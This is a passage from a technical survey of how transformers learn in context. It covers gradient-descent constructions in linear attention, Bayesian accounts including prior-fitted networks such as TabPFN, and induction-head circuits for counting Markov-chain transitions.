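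It also gives the error on prompts of a different length from those in training. With $N$ examples in each training prompt and $M$ in the test prompt, the error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by an amount of order $1/M + 1/N^2$. The second term remains even if the test prompt is infinitely long. For standard Gaussian inputs, the prediction then approaches $N/(N+d+1)$ times the correct value, which is 66% for a layer trained on 40 examples in 20 dimensions. The layer keeps the step size that suited its training prompts, whereas someone running gradient descent would take a longer step when given more examples.

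Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear target functions with random neural networks. If the task distribution favours no direction or sign, the best single layer still performs one step of gradient descent on *linear* regression. They suggest that the architecture keeps the network from exploiting richer structure in the outputs. The close match in the one-layer experiment is therefore better evidence of what linear attention can express than of whether training favours gradient descent.

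### Deeper networks and curvature correction

A network with several layers has more freedom and no longer follows plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies the same layer of linear attention twice. Early in training, its implicit weight vector aligned with the one produced by two gradient steps. Later the alignment declined because the network outperformed two gradient steps.

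They could explain the improvement by adding a single parameter to gradient descent. Their variant, GD++, also changes the inputs at every step:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\,x_j$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, so $X^\top X$ is the sum of all $x_i x_i^\top$. A linear-attention layer can make this change alongside the gradient step by including the inputs in its value vectors and scaling their contribution by $-\gamma$. The layer changes the new input in the same way, so a weight vector that fits the changed examples still gives the right prediction.

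The change helps because gradient descent learns at different speeds in different directions. Along an axis of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\lambda/N$. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, and progress along the axes with small eigenvalues is then slow. GD++ turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into

$$\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$$

which shrinks large eigenvalues and hardly affects small ones. For prompts with 25 examples, the researchers report eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7, and they read a value of $\gamma = 0.099$ out of the trained weights. With this $\gamma$, no eigenvalue in the range ends up above 1.5, while the smallest stays at about 0.095. The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from about 80 to at most 16, so a larger step becomes safe in all directions. Von Oswald and colleagues call this curvature correction,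 since the eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along each axis.

GD++ reproduced the looped network's loss and its behaviour on rescaled prompts, and averaging the trained and constructed weights again left the loss unchanged. The researchers then trained a network of five layers with separate weights. It matched GD++ almost perfectly once they had tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten parameters in all, and its loss was close to zero. But for this network, averaging the weights raised the loss. They suspect they had not corrected for every way that scaling in one layer can offset scaling in another. Until someone finds the right correction, the evidence that the five-layer network runs GD++ is only that their predictions match after this tuning.

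It is also debatable whether GD++ is still gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues note that its change to the inputs resembles the first terms of a Neumann series, which approximates the inverse of a matrix by a sum of matrix powers. Approximate inversion is also central to Newton's method, the algorithm that deep transformers run according to a rival account.

The theory for deeper networks is less complete. Ahn and colleagues first restrict the weights so that each layer can only take a preconditioned gradient step. For two layers, standard Gaussian data and symmetric matrices, they prove that the loss is lowest when the network takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they show only that certain preconditioned algorithms correspond to critical points of the training loss, or come arbitrarily close to them. The slope is zero at a critical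 point, which may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. When they let the layers change the inputs too, they find critical points that combine preconditioning with the input change of GD++. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, the algorithm is GD++ itself. They also prove that the loss can have several critical points, and they do not claim that all of them correspond to gradient methods.

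Their experiments support the idea that training ends up at these points. They trained three layers of linear attention on 5-dimensional inputs whose variances ranged from 1/16 to 1. Across the five runs, the loss approached zero and the matrices converged to multiples of the inverse covariance matrix, while their distance from plain gradient descent stayed the same. In the experiment that allowed changes to the inputs, the steps also grew from layer to layer. Ahn and colleagues find this plausible because the earlier layers have already evened out the eigenvalues, which makes longer steps safe.

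### Softmax attention and separate tokens

Unlike these networks, an ordinary transformer uses a softmax in its attention, normalizes its vectors, and usually receives each input and each output as a separate token.

The softmax gets in the way of gradient descent. For a small attention score $a$, the exponential is roughly $1 + a$. The $a$ is the dot product that the gradient step needs, but the 1 adds every example's output to the prediction regardless of its input. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a softmax layer with one head, it could not match a gradient step. A second head improved the result greatly, because its output can be subtracted from the first head's:

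$$(1 + a) - (1 + b) = a - b$$

The constant cancels, leaving a dot product. The researchers found this cancellation in the trained two-head layer. The unwanted off-diagonal entries in each head's matrix had opposite signs in the two heads, so the sum of the matrices was almost diagonal, as in the construction. The layer's loss was still somewhat higher than that of gradient descent. Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales each token's vector, also made the match worse, presumably because it discards information about the size of inputs and outputs.

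Ahn and colleagues analysed a simpler non-linearity, which sets negative attention scores to zero and keeps positive ones. The matrices that minimise the loss are the same as for linear attention, apart from the step size, when the model has one layer, the inputs are standard Gaussian and one row of the weights is fixed at zero.

Separate tokens are another obstacle because the construction needs each input in the same vector as its output, but an attention layer can copy them into one vector. Von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer network inputs and outputs as alternating tokens. It reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each position came to depend strongly on the neighbouring token and still only weakly on the others. This suggests that the first layer copies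 and the second takes the gradient step. They had to use softmax attention in the first layer because they could not train the network with linear attention there. Softmax therefore helps with copying, though it makes the gradient step less exact.

### Functions that are not linear

Gradient descent on a linear model could not by itself account for the two-layer networks and decision trees that Garg and colleagues' transformers learned in context. But a transformer also has small ordinary networks between its attention layers. If such a network first turns each input $x$ into a list of features $m(x)$, the next attention layer can take a gradient step on

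$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top m(x_i) - y_i)^2$$

This model is linear in the features but can be non-linear in $x$. For example, the rule $y = x^2$ becomes linear if the small network computes $m(x) = x^2$. With the examples $1 \to 1$ and $2 \to 4$, one gradient descent step from a weight of zero with $\eta = 2/17$ gives a weight of $\frac{1}{17}(1\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 4) = 1$. The prediction for the input 3 is then 9.

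Von Oswald and colleagues tested the idea on sine waves. Each task had a random height between 0.1 and 5 and a random shift, and the prompt contained ten points of the curve. The transformer consisted of one small network followed by one layer of linear attention. In a control, they trained only the small network and fixed the attention layer at the constructed weights, which perform a gradient step. The fully trained transformer and the control made similar predictions before and after the attention layer, and their losses matched. The result covers only one family of curves and one attention layer, and the researchers leave open how the small networks and attention interact in deep transformers.

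With a starting weight of zero, the prediction of such a network is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, k(x_i, x_{\text{query}}), \qquad k(x, x') = m(x)^\top m(x')$$

The function $k$, called a kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. On this reading, a single layer does little more than weight the known outputs by similarity, which is a smoother version of the nearest-neighbour method that proved too crude to match Garg and colleagues' network. Von Oswald and colleagues note that this description doesn't fit deeper networks. From the second layer on, the values hold the errors left by earlier layers, so the network corrects its first guess instead of averaging outputs again. In the worked example above, this correction raised the prediction from 3 to 4.5 in the second layer.

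Softmax attention compares tokens by the exponential of their dot product, which is a kernel. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) builds on this to propose that transformers may learn to classify in context by gradient descent with a kernel.

### Evidence from complete transformers

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) work with complete transformers from the start, including softmax, normalization and separate tokens for inputs and outputs. They prove that a fixed number of layers can perform a gradient step on one example. In their construction, attention copies the input to the position of its output. Later layers compute the current prediction, subtract the output, multiply the error by the input and update a weight vector stored in the activations. Repeating this group of layers handles more examples. Von Oswald and colleagues, whose own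 construction needs far fewer layers, doubt that training would find this one.

A second construction carries out ridge regression one example at a time. It avoids inverting a matrix by means of the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse when the matrix changes by a simple product:

$$(A + uv^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}u\,v^\top A^{-1}}{1 + v^\top A^{-1}u}$$

For the examples $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$ with a penalty of 1, the inverse starts at 1 and falls to $1/2$ after the first example and $1/6$ after the second. Multiplying the final value by $\sum_i x_i y_i = 10$ gives the ridge weight of about 1.67. The method needs more memory than gradient descent because the network must store a whole matrix. The number of entries per token grows with the square of the number of variables, while for the gradient step it grows linearly.

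Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers and compared their predictions with those of standard methods. On noiseless problems with 8 variables, a 16-layer network's predictions were very close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples. With fewer than 8 examples, they matched the predictions of the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, which is the one least squares uses. The network's predictions were far less close to those from one gradient step on all the examples, or from a single pass through them with one small step for each.

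Networks with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. The one-layer match was still poor, probably because these networks received inputs and outputs as separate tokens, so a single layer had to combine them and learn from them at the same time.

The resemblance to ridge regression at two to four layers is harder to interpret, because the data contained no noise and a penalty on large weights therefore brought no benefit. A few steps of gradient descent from zero also leave the weights too small, as the values 1 and 1.5 in the worked example show. The shallow networks may therefore have been running several steps of gradient descent, which the comparison did not include.

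Akyürek and colleagues used probes to find out what the networks compute in their intermediate layers. A probe is a small network trained to predict a given quantity from the activations of another network, whose weights stay fixed. On problems with 4 variables, the probes recovered the vector $X^\top y$, the sum of all $y_i x_i$, from about layer 7, and the least-squares weight vector from about layer 12, but could recover neither accurately from the input layer. As a control, the researchers trained a transformer on a single task that never changed, which it could solve without learning from its prompt. The probes were significantly worse at recovering $X^\top y$ from this transformer.

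The order fits an algorithm that first combines the examples and then works out the weights. It does not distinguish gradient descent from solving ridge regression directly, because $X^\top y$ appears in both the first gradient step from zero and the ridge regression formula. The probes had to be non-linear to work well, whereas both constructions store these quantities in a form a linear probe could read. So the trained network holds the same information as the constructions but encodes it differently.

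Akyürek and colleagues also tested networks with noise added to the outputs. If the task weights have variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. At every combination of variances they tried, this penalty also best matched the network's predictions. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues contains no such penalty, and they list noisy data among the cases their hypothesis does not yet cover.

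They expect their results on linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", and gradient descent to be perhaps one of many methods by which transformers learn in context. *Transformers as Statisticians* shows, with explicit constructions and in experiments, that a single transformer can select an algorithm to suit its prompt. One of the mechanisms it describes is a form of validation, which means fitting each method to some of the data and keeping the one with the smallest error on the rest. Such a transformer could apply a large penalty to a noisy prompt and a small one to a clean prompt without any change to its weights.

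## The view that the network predicts by Bayesian inference over tasks

Akyürek and colleagues trained networks whose predictions matched those of ridge regression with the right penalty for the noise. The Bayesian view attributes this match to the training objective and does not specify how the layers compute the predictions. It describes a trained network by its prior over tasks and Bayes' rule: the probability of a task given the examples is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the examples under that task.

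### Why low error requires the posterior mean

Let $S$ stand for everything the network receives before a prediction, i.e. the examples and the new input. Different tasks and different noise can lead to the same $S$ but to different outputs $y$, and the network can give only one number $c$ for all of them. Its expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-y)^2 \mid S\big] = \big(c - \mathbb{E}[y \mid S]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid S)$$

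The second part doesn't depend on $c$. The first is zero only if $c$ is the mean of the possible outputs, and this mean is an average over tasks:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid S] = \int f_w(x_{\text{query}})\,p(w \mid S)\,dw, \qquad p(w \mid S) \propto p(S \mid w)\,p(w)$$

Here $f_w$ is the function for task $w$, and $p(w)$ is the frequency of the task in training. To minimize the average error over all prompts, a network must therefore output the posterior mean for each one.

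The same reasoning applies when the network predicts a distribution over the next token. The best prediction is the posterior predictive distribution $p$, which averages the tasks' next-token distributions with weights $p(w \mid S)$. Predicting any other distribution $q$ raises the expected cross-entropy by $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$.

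This argument applies to any network, whatever its architecture, that can represent the posterior mean and is trained to the lowest possible loss. But it covers only prompts that occur in training. Inputs three times as large as usual almost never occurred when Garg and colleagues trained their network, so the loss hardly constrained its predictions on such inputs, and the predictions were poor.

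Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how closely a small transformer follows the posterior predictive distribution. They trained one network on flips of coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on flips of coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the first network should predict heads with probability 0.80, because the flips very probably came from a 0.8 coin. The second should predict $8/12$, or 0.67. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first network's loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the two exact Bayesian predictors.

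### Two predictors for linear regression

In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the training tasks come from a finite list of weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(M)}$, each equally likely, and the outputs contain Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of the examples under a given vector then falls exponentially with its squared errors, and the posterior mean of the weight vector is

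$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i}, \qquad \ell_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j)^2\Big)$$

This is the memorizing predictor, a weighted average of the stored vectors in which those that fit the examples best count most.

The generalizing predictor has a prior over all weight vectors, here a standard Gaussian, so $p(w)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|w\|^2/2)$. Multiplying this by the probability of the examples gives

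$$p(w \mid X, y) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(\|y - Xw\|^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2\big)\Big)$$

The posterior is also Gaussian, so its mean is at its peak, where the expression in the inner brackets is smallest. Ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$ minimizes the same expression, so its solution is the posterior mean.

A case with single-number inputs shows how far the two estimates can differ. Suppose the list contains only the weights 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. After the example $1 \to 2.5$, the weight 1 has an error of 1.5 and gets $\ell = e^{-4.5} = 0.011$, while the weight 3 has an error of 0.5 and gets $\ell = e^{-0.5} = 0.607$. The weight 3 therefore has 98% of the total, and the estimate is 2.96. Ridge regression gives $2.5/(1+0.25) = 2.0$.

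| Examples in the prompt | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| $1 \to 2.5$ | 2.96 | 2.0 |
| $1 \to -1$ | 1.00 | −0.8 |
| $1 \to -1$, ten times | 1.00 | −0.98 |

The example $1 \to -1$ comes from a task with a weight near −1, which isn't on the list. The memorizing predictor still puts almost all its probability on the weight 1, which misses the output by four standard deviations of the noise, because the weight 3 misses it by eight. More examples from this task raise that probability further. The prior gives −1 a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. For a task on the list, the memorizing predictor needs far fewer examples than ridge regression.

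Both predictors apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in their priors. A network trained on a finite list of tasks has the lowest training loss if it matches the memorizing predictor, but Raventós and colleagues found that networks depart from this optimum when the list is long. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this departure with a second level of Bayesian inference.

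Wurgaft and colleagues define the same pair of predictors for other problems. If each task is an urn of coloured balls, for example, the memorizing predictor averages over the urns in the training data, and the generalizing predictor counts the colours drawn so far and adds a small constant to each count. The formula that Edelman and colleagues use for Markov chains adds one to each count and is also a posterior mean of this kind.

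### Text as a mixture of hidden Markov models

Xie and colleagues had earlier applied this reasoning to text. In their model, each document has a concept $\theta$, for example that of a short biography, which governs how the document moves from one topic to the next. The tokens come from a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states are not visible but emit the visible tokens. The concept determines the chain's transition matrix. To predict the next token well, a network must infer the concept from the text so far, and a prompt can trigger the same inference. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", it resembles biographies, in which a nationality tends to follow a name. The prediction is

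$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\,p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

The difficulty is that prompts don't look like documents. A biography usually goes on from nationality to occupation, so "Mahatma Gandhi" is a very unlikely continuation after "German". Bayes' rule must find the right concept, $\theta^*$, in a text that is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues therefore compare each concept with $\theta^*$ by the average log-likelihood ratio per example,

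$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Apart from the prior, the weight of $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ is $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$. If $r_n(\theta)$ approaches a negative number, the wrong concept loses weight exponentially. When every example is half as probable under $\theta$ as under $\theta^*$, for instance, ten examples reduce its relative weight to $1/1024$.

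They prove that this happens if, for every wrong concept,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \| \theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up how much the two concepts' predictions differ over the $k$ tokens of an example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural transitions between examples. If the condition holds, then with enough examples the network's most likely answer is the same as under the right concept. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, even if the extra tokens all belong to the input, because the inputs also contain evidence about the concept. The proof assumes that the training documents include the right concept and that the network reproduces their distribution exactly.

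To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. In-context learning disappeared when all documents shared one concept or when the transitions between tokens were random. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts. The memorizing predictor would fail on these prompts for the same reason as in the regression example.

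The theory does not account for every result. With the smallest vocabulary, networks of 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on new documents, but reached 81% and 85% accuracy on prompts with 64 examples. The loss on documents evidently doesn't determine how accurate a network is on prompts, which are very unlike the documents. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and has no attention, reached 96%. This fits the claim that the Bayesian argument doesn't depend on the architecture, though Xie and colleagues suspect that LSTMs have an advantage because they resemble hidden Markov models.

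### Prior-fitted networks

The argument from the training loss also suggests a way to approximate Bayesian inference. Statisticians can often sample from a prior but can't calculate the integral over tasks. Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, avoid the integral by drawing data sets from the prior and training a transformer to predict some outputs in each data set from the remaining data. Their prior-data fitted networks approximate the posterior predictive distribution for any prior that one can sample. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each new data set needs only a forward pass.

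TabPFN applies the method to tables, such as patient records or credit histories. It takes the completed rows as examples and predicts the missing entry in a new row. According to *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), the training tasks for the first version came from random neural networks and from simple structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of the variables that cause it. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic data sets.

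The first version of TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows. The current one, described in *TabPFN-3* (2026), can handle a million rows if the table has no more than 200 columns, and it was still trained without real data. Prior Labs, which makes the model, reports that a single forward pass outperforms every other model on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets. The other models include gradient-boosted trees, the usual choice for tables until recently, tuned separately for each data set. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), TabArena is a fair test because its curators screened the data sets for leaks and duplicates, and every method gets the same training and test rows. But only two of the data sets have more than 100,000 rows, according to *TabAbax* (2026), so the benchmark can't settle the claim about a million rows.

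Outside evaluations suggest that TabPFN's lead shrinks as tables grow. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data sets, 27 of which have more than 100,000 rows. Open-source models of TabPFN's kind did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned traditional methods beat them on larger tables and on grouped data, such as several records from each patient. *FTFM* (2026), which presents a competing model, reports Elo ratings on BeyondArena's classification tasks, where a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons out of four. On small data sets, TabPFN-3 scored 1408 and CatBoost, a tuned gradient-boosted tree method, scored 1196. On medium ones they scored 1201 and 1180, and RealMLP, a tuned neural network, matched TabPFN-3.

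These results show that a transformer trained only on synthetic tasks can make predictions on real tables it has never seen. They don't show how close its predictions come to the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate for such a complex prior. *Universal priors* (2026) makes that comparison on a statistical estimation problem with a deliberately simple prior, and finds that the trained transformer comes very close to the exact Bayesian estimate. It is also unclear how much of TabPFN's performance comes from its prior. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that the second version changed both the prior and the architecture, and that a related model, TabDPT, uses no synthetic data.

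### Do language models pass a test for Bayesian prediction?

For a language model, no one can write down the prior and compare predictions directly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested a property that Bayesian predictions have under any prior, provided that the observations are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Given $n$ observations, the forecast for the next one must equal the forecast for any later one:

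$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

The martingale property requires that when a model generates further observations and adds them to its prompt, its forecasts stay the same on average, though they will move up or down, because the model's own output contains no new information. Take a coin that has landed heads in two of three flips. Adding one to each count gives a forecast of $3/5$ for heads. If the model now generates heads, the forecast rises to $4/6$, and if it generates tails, the forecast falls to $3/6$. The average is $\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{4}{6} + \frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{6} = \frac{3}{5}$, as before.

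Falck and colleagues gave language models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 lists of coin flips, numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or short descriptions of whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. They let the models continue the lists and compared the drift in the continuations with the range expected from a Bayesian model. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range for 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but left it more often over 100. In the main experiment with Gaussian numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 fell clearly outside the range. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on the patient descriptions, and both fell outside the range on that task. When the prompt contained more coin flips, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 about the coin shrank more slowly than it would in a Bayesian model. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in language models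 is not Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence against Bayesian inference, as Falck and colleagues recognize, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, 63% of 100-step continuations contain an error. The failures on short continuations of Gaussian numbers and patient descriptions are harder to explain this way. But the test only covers Bayesian predictors whose prior treats the observations as exchangeable. In a hidden Markov model, the order of tokens matters, and the forecast for the next token usually differs from the forecast for the token ten steps ahead. A network that inferred concepts exactly as Xie and colleagues describe could therefore fail the test. In their experiments, accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples.

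Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference over unordered examples, but ask how much these effects increase the loss. Suppose the right probability is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 for one order of the examples and 0.7 for another. Either forecast raises the expected loss by only about 0.03 bits, and averaging the two removes the error. With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the losses of two Qwen2.5 models were 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than those of the Bayesian forecasts, after a small adjustment to keep probabilities away from zero.

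With so many flips, however, the Bayesian forecast differs from the plain frequency of heads by less than 0.004, so a forecast close to one is also close to the other. Short prompts distinguish the two better. After a single symbol from an alphabet of four, plain frequencies give the other three symbols zero probability, whereas the language model, averaged over orders, gave unseen symbols up to 0.68. Chlon and colleagues find that the models' forecasts are closer to the Bayesian ones than to plain frequencies, most clearly when there are few examples. This shows that the models allow for outcomes they have not yet seen, which is only a weak test of Bayesian inference.

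*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by asking Llama 3.1 to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues note that this stability is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The probabilities would also stabilize if the model just kept repeating its earlier answers.

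### A description without a mechanism

Even where the Bayesian view predicts the network's outputs correctly, it doesn't explain how the network computes them. A network could reach the same posterior mean, the ridge solution, by taking many gradient steps, by updating an inverse matrix one example at a time, or by some method nobody has thought of.

One reply is that the two kinds of explanation complement each other. For example, in the proof by Mahankali and colleagues, the posterior mean is the target, and the gradient step is the network's best approximation to it. Similarly, TabPFN-3 retrieves labels by design, because its last step in classifying a row is to take an attention-weighted average of the labels in the completed rows. Its training pushes the result towards the posterior predictive distribution.

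Feder and Urbanke outline how a transformer could do the Bayesian calculation. A Bayesian predictor often needs only a few summary quantities from the prompt, such as the number of heads and tails for a coin. Attention can collect these, and the small networks between the attention layers can learn to turn them into a prediction. This also explains why problems are harder when simple counts are not enough. That was the case in one experiment, where each token stood for a pair of symbols from two independent Markov chains, and the code that assigned tokens to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, networks with two layers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token compared with a predictor given the code and both chains. A Bayesian predictor that did not use the pair structure would have lost 0.124. Networks with eight layers and more training lost 0.040, close to the 0.038 of the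 best possible predictor. These results fit the account, but they measure only predictions, so they can't confirm what the layers compute.

A related worry is that almost any behaviour looks Bayesian under a suitably chosen prior. Feder and Urbanke guarded against this by fixing the prior in advance and calculating how a Bayesian predictor should behave outside the training conditions. They trained a network on pairs with a fixed code, then tested it on sequences with shuffled tokens. They calculated that the loss of a Bayesian predictor with the training prior should stay about 2.24 bits per token above the minimum, however long the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the network's loss was 2.31 bits above the minimum.

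## The view that the network counts, copies and retrieves

A Bayesian predictor of a Markov chain needs little more than a count of which states have followed the current one. Attention can compute this count directly. Researchers have found a circuit that does this, called the induction head, in small models and in language models, and some propose that it accounts for most in-context learning. Researchers studying language models have added a kind of retrieval to this view, in which an internal vector encodes the familiar task that the prompt shows.

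### How an induction head works

An induction head makes a pattern more likely to repeat by raising the probability of B after a sequence such as A B C A. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit as a pair of attention heads in different layers.

In the first layer, a head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token into the position's vector. In the sequence A B C A, position 2 now holds "B, preceded by A", position 3 "C, preceded by B" and position 4 "A, preceded by C". In the second layer, the query at position 4 is its own token, A, and each key is the token copied in the first layer. Only the key at position 2 matches. The value at position 2 is its own token, B, which the head copies to position 4 as a candidate for the next token.

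The circuit needs two layers because of the copying step. In a one-layer network, the key at position 2 depends only on B and its position, and neither shows that B came after A.

An induction head works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, because it doesn't store which tokens often follow each other in the training data. Olsson and colleagues use this property to identify induction heads in large networks, where the weights are hard to read. They show the network a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. They count a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and its output makes that token more likely.

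### Counting transitions

If the current token has occurred several times, several keys match. Their scores are equal, so the softmax divides the attention equally among them, and the head's output is an average of the tokens that followed. For a Markov chain in state $i$, the entry for state $j$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij}}{N_i}$$

the share of earlier transitions from $i$ that led to $j$. Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head. They give explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that computes these shares, provided the weights are so large that positions without a match receive almost no attention.

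Counting transitions can give a different answer from counting single tokens. In the sequence A B A B A A, A has occurred four times and B twice. But the chain is now in state A, and A has been followed by B twice and by A once. With one added to each count, the estimated probability that the next state is A is 5/8 from single tokens and 2/5 from transitions.

| Strategy | Counts | Probability of A | Probability of B |
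|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Single-token counting | A four times, B twice | 5/8 = 0.625 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Transition counting | after A: A once, B twice | 2/5 = 0.4 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Edelman and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 100 tokens, each generated by a new Markov chain. Using new chains matters because networks trained on a short, fixed list of chains memorize the list, as Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) found in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*.

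The two-layer networks went through the three strategies in order. At first they gave every state the same probability. Their predictions soon resembled single-token counting, and for a long time the loss hardly improved. Then the loss dropped sharply to near the Bayesian optimum as the predictions shifted from single-token counting towards transition counting. Ten runs with different random seeds all showed these stages, though the loss dropped at different times. A one-layer network never made the final shift towards transition counting.

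The attention patterns confirm that the networks learned the circuit. After training, each position in the first layer attended to the one before it, and the last position in the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of its own state.

To explain the abrupt last stage of learning, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified network with two sets of trainable weights. One set determines how far back the first layer attends, and the other determines which states the second layer treats as a match. The network needs both to count transitions. For chains with two states, they calculated that the first training step moves the second layer towards matching each state with itself, but moves the first layer towards the current token, not the previous one. The weight on the previous token becomes the largest only after the second step, when the matching is partly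 in place. If the second layer changes little at first, the network is left counting single tokens.

The calculation also predicts that the first layer will temporarily attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only the previous token is useful. Edelman and colleagues observed this in real transformers shortly before the final drop, which suggests that the analysis captures part of how they learn. The analysis explains the long plateau less well, because the simplified network spends little or no time on single-token counting.

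Evidence also suggests that the simpler solution delays the better one. Edelman and colleagues trained networks on two-state chains in which A is about as likely to switch to B as B is to switch to A. Both states are then about equally common in the long run, so single-token counts are almost useless for predicting the next state. These networks learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. However, the two rows of the transition matrix are also nearly mirror images in such chains, so each transition provides information about both rows, which may also have made learning easier.

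### Combining contexts of different lengths

In another experiment, the next state depended on the previous two. A network with three heads per layer first guessed uniformly, then counted single tokens, then pairs, then triples, again with plateaus and sudden drops. Networks with a single head got no further than pairs.

Longer dependencies make exact counting unreliable. With five states, there are 25 possible pairs, so in a sequence of 64 tokens each pair occurs only two or three times on average. Plain counting also gives a probability of zero to any continuation that has not yet occurred. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an induction head can avoid both problems if its weights are not too large, because it then also uses partial matches.

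Suppose the next state depends on the last $k$ tokens. In their construction, $k$ heads in the first layer copy the $k$ preceding tokens into each position. The second layer compares them with the last $k$ tokens of the sequence. If $n_s$ of them match at position $s$, that position gets an attention score of $\beta n_s$, and the predicted probability of state $m$ is

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}}$$

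where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$. With a very large $\beta$, only full matches count, if there are any. With $\beta = 0$, all positions count equally and the head counts single tokens.

In A B A B A A, for example, the pair A A occurs only at the end, so exact counting has no next token to count. The two tokens before each of positions 3 to 6 match the pair in one of its two places. These positions get equal weight, and three of the four hold an A, so the head gives A a probability of 3/4. The construction also allows a separate $\beta$ for each place. If a match on the most recent token counts twice as much as a match on the older one, the probability of A is 2/3.

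Earlier language models, which counted short runs of words, used a similar remedy called Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. It mixes the word frequencies observed after contexts of different lengths in fixed proportions. In an induction head, the proportions depend on the sequence. Full matches dominate when there are many, and partial matches take over when there are no full ones. An induction head can also use matches with gaps, whereas Jelinek–Mercer smoothing only shortens the context by dropping its oldest words.

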